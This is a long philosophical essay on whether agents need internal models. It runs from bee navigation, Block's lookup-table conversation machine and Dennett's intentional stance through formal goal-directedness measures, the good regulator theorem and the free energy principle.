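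There is little evidence that ants use anything more than path integration, the view of the skyline and a systematic search when those fail. The case for maps is stronger in bees. *The Role of Landscapes and Landmarks in Bee Navigation* contrasts memory for particular routes with a more general memory of the landscape, in which vectors connect places. The advantage of the general memory grows with the number of places, since ten sites have 45 direct routes between them, far too many to learn one by one.

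Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, argues that bees have such a landscape memory. His evidence comes from radar tracking and from studies of bees that follow the waggle dance, which a forager uses to indicate the direction and distance of food. He proposes that a bee links remembered views into a network of places, and that a bee following a dance already expects the landscape features it will meet. He calls his model intuitive, and it is less explicit about mechanism than Cruse and Wehner's network.

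*Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex*, which models a navigation centre in the insect brain, suggests that a two-way link between views and positions would be better evidence of a map than a shortcut. An animal with a map should be able to recover its vector from a familiar view and predict the view from the vector. The model can navigate without doing either. At the time, researchers had also not found insect cells comparable to those that support the case for maps in vertebrates, though insects might use entirely different cells.

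In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that walking bumblebees could keep several vectors from path integration in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place to get home. The paper describes both abilities as fundamental requirements of a vector-based map and as a plausible foundation for more flexible navigation.

This narrows the gap between the two sides. A bee that had stored a home vector for each familiar place, and could subtract any one from any other, could travel directly between any two of those places, much as a person can with a list of coordinates. Cruse and Wehner could still argue that the vectors are separate entries rather than a map of the area, but it would be hard to name a journey that required one.

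## The lookup table and the Martian observer: agency defined by behaviour

A bee with enough stored vectors could fly between any two familiar places without combining the vectors into a map. The philosopher Ned Block took storage much further in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every reply in a list.

Block argues against a view of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because judges can be gullible, he first improves the view to say that a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being unusually clever.

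To build the machine, a large team writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one of the two people always replies sensibly. The team might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

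An observer could also describe the robot at the junction with a table from histories to actions, but the robot itself didn't use that table. Block's machine works by searching its table, and needs only a little internal state to keep its place in the conversation.

### The size of the table

Block considers an objection based on the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If we arbitrarily assume that 10¹⁵ of these make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations.

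A second version of the machine stores a tree with just one reply to each remark the judge might make at each point. This tree branches only on the judge's remarks, but it still soon becomes too large.

| Remarks by the judge | Replies to store for the last remark | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁵ | |
| 2 | 10³⁰ | |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ | atoms in the Earth: about 10⁵⁰ |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | atoms in the observable universe: about 10⁸⁰ |
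| 50 (an hour) | 10⁷⁵⁰ | |

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly. If that were true, nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, whatever the laws of physics. He also suggests ways to make the machine smaller. The test could use Basic English, which has 850 words, and the machine could have stock replies for when it is stuck. Real people misread questions, get bored and complain about the test, so a convincing machine wouldn't have to be perfect. He accepts that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

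Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without needing exponentially growing resources. This definition would exclude the lookup table, but Block thinks anyone who accepts it concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on how a system produces its replies.

The table's size matters more when we ask about agents that could exist. In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) define an agent as something that builds a world model, uses it to compare actions, and can reliably carry out the best one. They consider a commuter choosing between walking and taking the bus. A table would need an entry for every combination of weather, delays, timing and goals, so they conclude that a realistic agent must instead encode general relations, such as rain making walking less attractive. This doesn't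 conflict with Block's argument, which requires only that the table be conceivable. But it suggests we can be confident that anything we meet that converses well isn't just looking up whole conversations.

### Whose intelligence?

Block thinks his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of that pun and typed it in. He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own ability at chess.

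Block rejects the objection that every computer program owes its intelligence to its programmers. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he argues, the resulting intelligence would be the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence is not her parents'.

In a footnote, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come about by a cosmic accident. So the main reason for his verdict must be that the machine's processing is so simple and lacks the "richness" intelligence requires, not that people wrote the table. Block admits he can't say much about what this richness is. He thinks a clear counterexample doesn't need such an account, just as we can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one.

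Block calls his conclusion psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. This view excludes only some kinds of processing, so it doesn't require all intelligent beings to think as humans do. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine is unintelligent because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processes. The machine's behaviour does differ from a person's in some ways, since it has no information about events after its programmers finished and its conversation eventually runs out. Block answers that a castaway would know no recent news either, and that people eventually die.

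If Block is right, two systems could fit the same external description even though only one of them thinks. We could tell them apart by looking inside, as we did with the two thermostats.

### The Martians and the stockbroker

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, takes the opposite approach. He describes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, we use what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed, which lets us predict when an alarm clock will ring without having to open it. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to want and, given its situation, what it ought to believe, then predict that it will act to get what it wants.

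On Dennett's view, to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict using the intentional stance. He argues that this doesn't give beliefs to every object. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. But we already knew it wouldn't move, he replies, so the intentional stance gives us no extra predictive power.

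The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder case, in which Martians are so good at physics that they can predict every human movement from the motion of particles, without needing to mention our beliefs. If having beliefs depends on being predictable from the intentional stance, do we have beliefs only from the point of view of less intelligent observers?

Dennett says that the Martians would be missing something objective. They can predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes when he phones in an order for 500 shares in General Motors, and the vibrations of his vocal cords as he speaks. But if they don't see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways, with about the same effect on the market, they have missed a real pattern.

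He also imagines a contest in which a human and a Martian overhear a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss. She asks him to buy wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating details such as how the car slows down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision, so the human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

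Even if the Martians had calculated every other way of placing the share order and predicted the same result each time, they would have a long list of separate predictions and no explanation of why so many of them agreed. The table of Masha's lunches had the same weakness.

### A pattern as a shorter description

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains more precisely what makes a pattern real. His example is a picture of 900 dots arranged in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates runs of ten black dots with runs of ten white dots, which produces five black bars. Random errors then change some of the dots.

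We could transmit the picture dot by dot, using one bit for each of its 900 dots. We could also state the pattern and list the exceptions. Suppose that stating the pattern and the number of exceptions takes 50 bits. Each exception takes another 10 bits, enough to pick out one dot from up to 1,024.

| Dots that break the pattern | Length of the description | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50 + 90 = 140 bits | 760 bits |
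| 45 | 50 + 450 = 500 bits | 400 bits |
| 85 | 50 + 850 = 900 bits | none |

A more efficient code can use fewer bits than a plain list. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the best codes use about 0.81 bits per dot, or roughly 780 bits in total including the pattern. But if half the dots are wrong at random, the picture is pure noise, and no code averages fewer than 900 bits.

For Dennett, a pattern exists if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody thinks of that description. An observer may reasonably choose a simple pattern with many exceptions over a complicated one with few, depending on how serious errors would be and how much time she has.

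He uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, to extend this to agents. If exactly three of a cell's neighbours are on, the cell will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise, it will be off. In principle, some ten trillion cells could form a general-purpose computer that plays chess. An observer could predict the computer's next move by applying the rule to every cell through many thousands of steps. If she knew that it was playing chess, she could just look for a good move instead, although she would sometimes be wrong.

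Jerry Fodor thinks beliefs are structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought", and that our everyday talk of belief works because it picks them out. Dennett regards this as a separate empirical claim. The pattern in our behaviour could come from brain processes that have no such structure, much as many small random events can add up to a smooth curve. In 1981 he thought some version of the language of thought would probably prove correct, because the brain must somehow avoid a combinatorial explosion, but he insisted that this outcome wasn't inevitable.

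Dennett called his view "mild realism" because the patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. It is also close to instrumentalism, since nothing beyond successful prediction determines what someone believes. Two observers might interpret the same woman differently and predict her behaviour equally well overall, yet disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, even if one of them correctly predicts what she does. A realist like Fodor would say that facts about her brain determine which description is correct.

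Dennett counts the thermostat as a believer, though at the bottom of the scale. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, that talk of beliefs is legitimate only when it unifies events that otherwise have nothing in common. The rule would exclude the thermostat, presumably because the bending of its metal strip already unifies everything it does.

Block's machine poses a different problem for the argument from compression. We can describe its replies far more briefly by saying that it answers as Aunt Bertha would than by listing them. This pattern is real by Dennett's test, even if the table arose by accident. Block can accept the pattern and still deny that the machine has Aunt Bertha's thoughts. So compression shows that talk of beliefs captures something real about behaviour, but not that such talk settles what the system itself is like.

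### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a mapping from inputs to outputs and an *agent* by a goal that it pursues. An observer considers many possible devices and many possible agents, and works out how probable the observed behaviour would be on average under each hypothesis. Call these averages D for devices and G for agents. If the observer starts out thinking that the two hypotheses are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

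P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

They tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move using only its last move and what is in the cell in front of it. An agent takes a shortest route to one of the balloons, with some mistakes. The numbers below are −ln D and −ln G, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | More probable |
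|---|---|---|---|
| runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device |

When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, the difference is 6.85, so the odds in favour of an agent are e^6.85, or about 940 to 1. This is closely related to compression, because the more probable a hypothesis makes some behaviour, the fewer bits it takes to describe it using that hypothesis.

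The result for random movement shows that a high probability doesn't always mean a good explanation. The observer is 92% confident that the triangle is a device, but guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would score 100 × ln 4, about 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis. The results also depend on the list of goals. The list contained only the four balloons, so the observer couldn't consider whether the triangle that turns at walls "wants to avoid walls".

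Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer already knows where the system ends and what its inputs and outputs are. The observer also has to supply the possible devices and goals, how plausible each one is, and a model of the environment for working out the best actions. If the possible devices include every computer program, some of them will imitate agents, which makes the distinction between devices and agents much weaker. Penalising programs that take a long time to run helps to restore it. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is relative to the observer.

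The system doesn't need to represent its goal, because the observer calculates the shortest routes. The paper's example is a network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which can choose strong moves without searching ahead. We can describe the network as a device, with a huge list of numbers, or more simply as an agent that wants to win at Go. By the same reasoning, Block's machine would probably be an agent, since its table is enormous and the goal of sounding like Aunt Bertha is comparatively simple.

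### Changing what an action does

We can't always tell by observation alone whether a system acts *because* of what its actions achieve. In 2022 Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a causal test for this. An agent, they said, is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler. A thermostat that still switches the cooler on when the room is cold fails the test. If we widen the system to include an electrician who would rewire the thermostat, the wider system passes.

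The test needs a choice of variables and some way of finding out what would happen if we changed how they affect each other. It doesn't say how a system must adapt, so it doesn't mention internal representations either. (Whether one can recover a world model from the policy of a sufficiently capable agent is a question for a later case.)

Block's machine is a difficult case for this test. Its table stays the same whatever effect its sentences have on the judge, which suggests that it isn't an agent. But if the judge tells it that "yes" now means "no", the table will contain sensible replies to that too. We would have to decide whether this is a change of policy or another branch of the old one.

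Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure of goal-directedness in 2024 that comes in degrees. It compares how well we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a particular goal, with some allowance for error, and by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse repeatedly chooses between two tunnels, and only one leads to cheese. If it chooses correctly 80% of the time, the measure gives

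0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits per choice

A mouse that always chose correctly would score 1 bit, and one that chose at random would score 0.

This measure needs a goal or set of possible goals to test, and a causal model that identifies the choices and their effects. If the goal is to keep a room near 20 °C, a thermostat can get the highest score that its two possible actions allow. The measure would therefore support the claim that the thermostat's behaviour is directed at an outcome, but not that anything inside it represents that outcome.

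### Unity of purpose

Nicholas Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026), calls what such behavioural accounts describe *outcome-directedness*. He reserves *goal-directedness* for accounts on which real internal representations help to produce a system's behaviour. He points out that the two kinds of account treat coherence differently. By coherence he means, loosely, that an agent doesn't keep acting in ways that undermine its other actions. For example, someone at a buffet who wants both to eat a lot and to keep her friends' respect may achieve neither unless she weighs the two against each other in a fairly stable way.

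A hypothetical cleaning robot stores two goals, a full battery and a clean floor. It drives to the charger, leaves before it has charged, starts to clean, and then turns back. At every moment it may plan its next trip perfectly. A realist could open it up and find both goals, each with its own content, but an observer who only watched the robot would struggle to find any goal that predicted what it did.

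Shea concludes that behaviour-based accounts require some coherence, because they attribute goals on the basis of a pattern in behaviour, and behaviour that keeps undoing itself has too little pattern. Realist accounts don't automatically require coherence, but he argues that they should, because agents characteristically have ways of keeping their goals and actions consistent.

The grid experiment shows how a behavioural account makes coherence part of agency. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Orseau and colleagues allowed for this by letting agents switch goals, which improved the agent score from 92.14 to 30.30 (lower is better), against 64.49 for a device. But each switch adds a penalty to the score. At step 20, for example, the penalty is about ln 21 + ln 4, or 4.4, while guessing a move at random adds only ln 4, or 1.4. A system that changed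 its goal at every step would therefore quickly stop looking like an agent.

Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, as he must, since he thinks people are often substantially incoherent. He also argues that the risk of incoherence grows as systems get better at planning, because they have more ways to undo with one action what they were trying to achieve with another. Someone designing an artificial agent would therefore have to use its architecture or training to promote coherence. This seems right for systems with several competing goals. A system with a single goal may hardly need such mechanisms, although it could still choose actions that defeat that goal.

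The difference between these accounts may affect how we ought to treat artificial systems. In a 2024 report on AI welfare, Robert Long and colleagues argued that a system might have moral status, meaning it would matter morally for its own sake, if it were conscious or had "robust agency". Robust agency involves pursuing goals through states such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Shea reads this as a realist notion, which requires real internal representations and calculations that use them.

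On that reading, passing a behavioural test isn't enough. Block's machine could beg the judge not to switch it off in the same words a frightened person would use, but it would only be retrieving a line somebody else had written. Dennett's position makes the plea harder to dismiss, since he holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being predictable from the intentional stance. No such table could exist in practice, so a real system that pleaded convincingly would need some other mechanism, and we would have to find out what it was.

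Coherence also affects what it would mean to treat such a system well. If the cleaning robot had moral status because of its goals, we would want to know what would be good for it. But we couldn't tell from its two goals alone whether to let it finish charging or send it back to the floor, because it has no stable way of ranking them.

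## The thermostat and the doorstop: must a good regulator have a model?

Unlike the cleaning robot, which has two goals and keeps undoing its own work, a thermostat has one job and does it well. Few people would say that it needs a model of the room, but a famous result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, seems to contradict them. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove what their title states. They wrote that designers had treated making a model as optional and that the theorem made it compulsory. They also applied the theorem to the brain. Because the brain acts as a regulator for its owner's survival, it would have to learn by forming models of its surroundings, which Craik had proposed only as a hypothesis.

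### What the 1970 theorem proves

A regulator in Conant and Ashby's sense responds to the state of some system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. Suppose a day is equally likely to be cold, mild or hot, and a controller can heat a room, cool it or do nothing.

| Response | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| heat | comfortable | too hot | too hot |
| do nothing | too cold | comfortable | too hot |
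| cool | too cold | too cold | comfortable |

Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

A controller might respond correctly on mild and hot days but toss a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat. The room is then comfortable with probability 5/6 and too cold with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. If the controller always heats on cold days, the entropy falls to zero.

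The proof generalises this step. If a regulator mixes two responses to the same state, and they lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the one whose outcome is already more common overall. So the best regulators never mix such responses. They may still mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby call this unnecessarily complex. Without it, the regulator's response r is a function of the system's state s:

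r = h(s)

In the theorem, "model" means only this function, which may be constant. If closing the shutters kept a room comfortable in any weather, the best regulator would close them every day, and h would map cold, mild and hot to the same response. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) argues that it makes no sense to call such a regulator a model of the system. At the other extreme, a device that only copies the system's state to its output would also count as a model under this definition.

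The title overstates the result in other ways. "Every" is too strong, because Conant and Ashby accept that an unnecessarily complex regulator can be just as successful without being a model. Their proof also assumes that the regulator's response can depend on the exact state of the system, so it doesn't cover regulators that have only partial information about that state. And a regulator can achieve very low entropy while doing its job badly, as a thermostat would if it reliably heated a room to 350 °F (177 °C).

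Conant and Ashby regarded correcting errors after they occur as a primitive kind of regulation. An ordinary thermostat works this way, turning on the heater only after the room gets cold. A cow does better because its skin senses an icy wind and its body produces more heat before its blood cools.

The function h is an external description, like the rule e(w) for the first thermostat. Such a rule shows neither that a regulator lacks an inner model nor that the regulator is a model.

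### Not knowing which choice will come

Wentworth's online post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) repairs the theorem in two stages. In the first, the regulator receives some data x instead of the system's state and must maximise expected utility. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior (the same probabilities for the system's state), the regulator faces the same decision in both cases. A regulator with no unnecessary variation therefore responds to both in the same way, as though it had calculated the posterior and thrown away the data.

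*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) proves a similar result for entropy. The entropy case is harder because the regulator can't treat each set of data separately. If a room is always at 18 °C after one reading and always at 24 °C after another, its temperature has zero entropy given either reading, but one bit overall if the two readings are equally common. The post stresses that all these theorems concern a regulator's behaviour, not its internal workings.

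Wentworth's second stage does reach the inside. The regulator receives x, keeps a summary m, and then has to act using only m and some later data y. He requires four things:

- The regulator's choices maximise expected utility.
- Information arrives at different times, so the regulator has to store some of it.
- It stores as little as it can without choosing worse.
- For any two different posteriors, some value of y would make different choices best.

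The robot with the unreliable lamp illustrates the last condition. Its belief that the charger is on the left was 0.80 after one red reading and 0.94 after two. If the robot only has to pick the more likely side, it can treat these cases alike. But suppose that finding the charger is worth 10 points, and that a later signal sometimes means the robot can get 9 points by not turning. Turning left is worth 8 points on average after one red reading and 9.4 after two, so the robot should take the 9 points after one reading but turn left after two. If that signal might come, the robot's memory has to distinguish the two cases.

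Wentworth proves that, under these conditions, posteriors and summaries m correspond one to one. The regulator would make a wrong choice for some y if two posteriors shared a summary, and it would store a distinction that never helps if one posterior had two summaries.

This is a much better reason than the 1970 theorem gives to expect something like a model inside an agent. But the conditions are demanding, and a robot with plenty of spare memory could keep the raw readings instead of summarizing them. The summary also needn't look like a probability. Any set of labels would do, even the positions of a lever. Someone who denied that the robot's single bit was about the lamp could also deny that these labels were about the charger.

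### Models in control theory

The internal model principle in control engineering, which Francis and Wonham formulated in 1976, is related to the 1970 theorem but more precise. It holds that, under certain assumptions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them.

Suppose a heating system keeps a room at exactly 21 °C while the temperature outside rises and falls each day. If the controller senses only the room temperature, its reading is the same at noon and at midnight, so the reading can't determine when it supplies more heat. Something inside the controller must therefore go through its own daily cycle.

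Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind a general version of the principle. The environment must run independently of the controller, and the whole system must eventually reach its target states and stay there. From then on, the controller must not depend on its input. Each state of the environment must occur with exactly one state of the whole system. They consider the last assumption hard to justify in practice, and point out that the assumption about input fails for a controller that has to react to noise to stay within a margin.

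They use "model" to mean a coarse-graining whose groups change in a predictable way, like the canteen menu divided into meat and dairy. The controller goes through a simplified version of what the larger system does. They note that this relation exists in the theorist's description of the two systems, so it need not correspond to a separate mechanism in the controller.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, avoids these assumptions by measuring how far regulation simplifies what happens. Without heating, a record of a room's temperature follows the weather, whereas with good heating it may be nearly constant and so have a much shorter description. Let Δ be the number of bits by which the regulator shortens the shortest possible description. Let M be the number of bits that one saves by describing the regulator and the world together, which Ruffini uses as his measure of a model.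 Given the record, the probability of any particular combination of world and regulator is then at most

C × 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. If M is 10 bits less than Δ, this limit is about 1,000 times lower than if they are equal. The calculation starts by assuming that simpler programs are more probable, and no algorithm can find the shortest description in every case. Ruffini also concludes that combinations with little shared information are improbable as a group. A limit on each one doesn't obviously establish that, because there may be a great many of them.

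### A model for every good regulator

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem that assumes almost nothing about the regulator. They ask when an observer can consistently interpret an agent's internal states as beliefs about its environment.

Let x be the state of the agent and y the state of its environment. At each step, x determines an action. The environment then moves to a new state y′ and produces a sensor reading, and the agent uses the reading to move to a new state x′. An observer chooses a *good set* G of pairs (x, y) that count as success. A *regulating set* R is a collection of these pairs with three properties:

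- It contains at least one pair.
- Every pair in it belongs to G.
- If the present pair is in R, the next one is too.

If such a set exists and the system starts inside it, the system will succeed indefinitely, so Virgo and colleagues call the agent a good regulator.

Next they define an *interpretation map*, which assigns a belief to each internal state. Earlier work on such maps used probabilities and required them to change according to Bayes' rule. Here a belief is just a set of possibilities:

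ψ(x) = all the states y for which (x, y) is in R

Consistent beliefs must change as a careful reasoner's would. She starts with the possibilities in ψ(x), works out what the action would do to each, and removes any result that doesn't fit the sensor reading. Everything that remains must be in the new belief, ψ(x′), which may also include other possibilities because a reasoner may forget things.

The proof is short because R and ψ contain the same information. The pair (x, y) is in R exactly when y is in ψ(x). So requiring a system in R to stay in R means requiring that if y is in ψ(x), then y′ is in ψ(x′), which is the consistency condition. Similarly, if every pair in R belongs to G, then whatever the agent "believes" implies that its goal is met. An agent is therefore a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way.

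### The thermostat's two beliefs

A thermostat controls a heater in a room. The temperature rises by 1 °C per step when the heater is on and falls by 1 °C when it is off. After each step, the thermostat switches the heater off if the temperature is 22 °C or more and on if it is 20 °C or less. At 21 °C it leaves the heater as it is. The good set contains every pair in which the temperature is 20, 21 or 22 °C.

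The system can stay in this range by repeating a cycle of four pairs:

(on, 20) → (on, 21) → (off, 22) → (off, 21) → (on, 20)

These pairs form the regulating set. In them, the heater is on at 20 and 21, so the belief for "on" is {20, 21}. Likewise, the belief for "off" is {21, 22}. The table shows the check for every update that can occur.

| State and belief | Reading | What a careful reasoner could conclude | New state and belief |
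|---|---|---|---|
| on, {20, 21} | 21 | {21} | on, {20, 21} |
| on, {20, 21} | 22 | {22} | off, {21, 22} |
| off, {21, 22} | 21 | {21} | off, {21, 22} |
| off, {21, 22} | 20 | {20} | on, {20, 21} |

In each row the new belief includes the reasoner's conclusion, so the interpretation is consistent. It also involves forgetting, since a reading of 21 determines the exact temperature but the thermostat's next state is compatible with two.

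The new theorem applies to this thermostat, but the thermostat doesn't satisfy the assumptions of the internal model principle. Even within its target range, its next state depends on the reading, because "on" can lead to either "on" or "off".

The thermostat's dynamics limit which beliefs the observer can assign to it. If she swaps the beliefs assigned to "on" and "off", "on" means {21, 22}, and heating should take the room to 22 or 23. But at a reading of 22 the thermostat switches to "off", which now means {20, 21} and excludes the actual temperature, so this interpretation fails.

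### The doorstop's one belief

A doorstop regulates a door by holding it open. It has one internal state, so the map gives it one fixed belief, which is the whole regulating set. In the simplest case, this belief is "the door is open". A door that is open with the doorstop in place will still be open a moment later, so the belief passes the consistency test and the doorstop has a model too.

Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial because the belief doesn't depend on anything that happens in the doorstop. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who interviews witnesses and gradually rules out suspects. Her internal state changes in many ways as she learns, and the beliefs an observer assigns to her would change with it. The thermostat is much closer to the doorstop because it has only two beliefs, which overlap. Virgo and colleagues suggest that many simulated agents, such as Beer's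 catching agent, lie in between.

This is how Virgo and colleagues reconcile the theorem with agents that seem to work without models. It also makes the theorem a weak argument against people like Brooks, who could accept that his robots have models in a sense that also applies to doorstops. Anyone who disagrees with him would have to show that a robot's model is far from trivial, and Virgo and colleagues don't yet offer a way to measure that.

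The theorem covers agents that regulate themselves as well as those that regulate their surroundings. An observer could define the good set for Conant and Ashby's cow by its blood temperature alone. The interpretation map would still assign the cow beliefs about its surroundings, because each state of its body would correspond to the kinds of weather in which it can stay warm. But the proof assumes a deterministic system that changes in separate steps, and Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend the proof to systems with random changes.

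### Whose model is it?

Virgo and colleagues say that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the agent. The observer decides where the agent ends, what it is trying to do, and which regulating set describes how it does so. Dennett's intentional stance inspired their approach, and like him they say that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

The thermostat's beliefs can depend heavily on the choice of goal. Suppose another observer is satisfied with anything from 19 to 25 °C. The largest regulating set then gives "on" the belief that the temperature is between 19 and 24, and "off" the belief that it is between 20 and 25. Nothing in the thermostat has changed, but its beliefs have become much vaguer. The original four pairs are still a regulating set for this wider goal, so the observer could also keep the more precise beliefs.

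She could even treat the room as the agent. The same four pairs assign a room at 20 °C the belief that the heater is on, a room at 22 °C the belief that it is off, and a room at 21 °C no belief either way. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from a technical choice about timing, their definition of regulation treats agent and environment alike.

Their view seems right about the beliefs that this theorem supplies, but it doesn't follow that all representation depends on an observer. Someone who accepts Millikan's theory of the frog's signal could say that evolution, not the observer, determines what counts as success for an organism. Virgo and colleagues mention a similar option from the enactive tradition, in which the good set contains the states where the system still exists. This would remove the observer's choice of goal, but there may still be several regulating sets to choose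 from, as the wider temperature range shows.

Error is also a difficulty. While the system stays in the regulating set, the beliefs are always true, because ψ(x) lists every environmental state that occurs with x in that set. A belief can be false only if the system starts outside the set or the environment stops behaving as the model assumes. Even then, the theorem allows the observer to take the belief to be about the room and call it false, or about the sensor and call it true, as with the candle held near the first thermostat.

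The earlier cases were about whether we could describe an agent without representations. This theorem shows that we can always describe a good regulator as having them, in a thin sense. If being able to describe an agent without representations doesn't show that it lacks them, being able to describe a regulator with them doesn't show that it has them. Virgo and colleagues also don't claim that the beliefs cause the behaviour. They say that their models arise from a system's dynamics and are not there to explain those dynamics.

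### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle leads to a similar claim about a much wider range of systems. It separates a system's internal states from the external states around it by a boundary called a Markov blanket, which consists of sensory and active states. Internal and external states influence each other only through this blanket. A cell's membrane and a person's senses and muscles are rough examples.

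A system that persists tends to stay in states that are typical of it, as a fish stays in water. Its *surprisal* is −ln p, where p is the probability of the states it occupies, so typical states have low surprisal. According to the principle, one can read the internal states as encoding a probability distribution over external states. The *variational free energy* is then

F = surprisal + D

where D measures how far the encoded distribution is from the correct posterior. D is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprisal.

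In a simplified example, a certain reading has a joint probability of 0.3 with a cold room and 0.1 with a warm room. Its total probability is therefore 0.4, and its surprisal is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. If the internal state encodes a fifty-fifty belief, D is 0.14 and F is 1.06. Changing the belief to the correct posterior, 75% for a cold room, reduces F to 0.92. To reduce F further, the system has to act to get less surprising readings.

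Philosophers disagree about whether this involves representation. Pezzulo and Sims (2021), in *Modelling ourselves*, trace the disagreement to four things that people look for in one:

- an internal variable that is separate from what it represents
- a structure that resembles the structure of its target
- content that can be accurate or inaccurate
- a use before or in the absence of the external event

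Andy Clark and the philosopher Jakob Hohwy take the principle to mean that organisms represent their surroundings, while others think it describes organisms that stay coordinated with their surroundings without representing them. The thermostat's contact meets the first requirement but not the last, since the thermostat can't use it to prepare for a cold night. Pezzulo and Sims conclude that the principle can't settle the debate, though it can reveal what each side assumes.

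They also distinguish *having* a model from *being* one. The human visual system has partly separate pathways for what an object is and where it is. This division matches the fact that the same object can be in different places, and evolution may have built it into the anatomy. In this sense, a brain might be a model of that fact without having any state that stands for it. Pezzulo and Sims cite Conant and Ashby for the claim that an agent must have or be a model to control its environment, but the 1970 theorem gives that claim little support.

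Critics of the free energy principle accuse its defenders of confusing the map with the territory. A scientist may use equations for inference to describe a cell's chemistry, but the cell itself may not be inferring anything. Meteorologists likewise use equations to predict a storm without concluding that the storm solves them.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that their theory distinguishes the map from the territory. The scientist's model describes a system that behaves as if it had a model of its own. They say they don't need to assume that the system literally performs inference. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston adds that such a description can be exact at the right scale. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere when calculating its orbit, but someone landing there needs to know about the craters.

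This answers the charge of confusion as long as the "as if" is kept. But Ramstead and colleagues also argue that any system represents whatever it can be modeled as estimating, and that it is "mathematically indisputable" that systems which estimate statistics represent or encode beliefs. The mathematics may show that a system's internal states track its surroundings, but it can't settle whether tracking is enough for representation, which is what Hutto and Myin dispute in the case of the frog.

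The principle's wide scope makes this harder to accept. Ramstead and colleagues say that most things behave like maps at some level of description. They also hold that the environment models the system, because the boundary between the two works in both directions. On their view, a room has a model of its thermostat, and this time they don't present this as one observer's optional way of looking at the room.

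## General goal-reaching agents: recovering a model of the environment from behaviour

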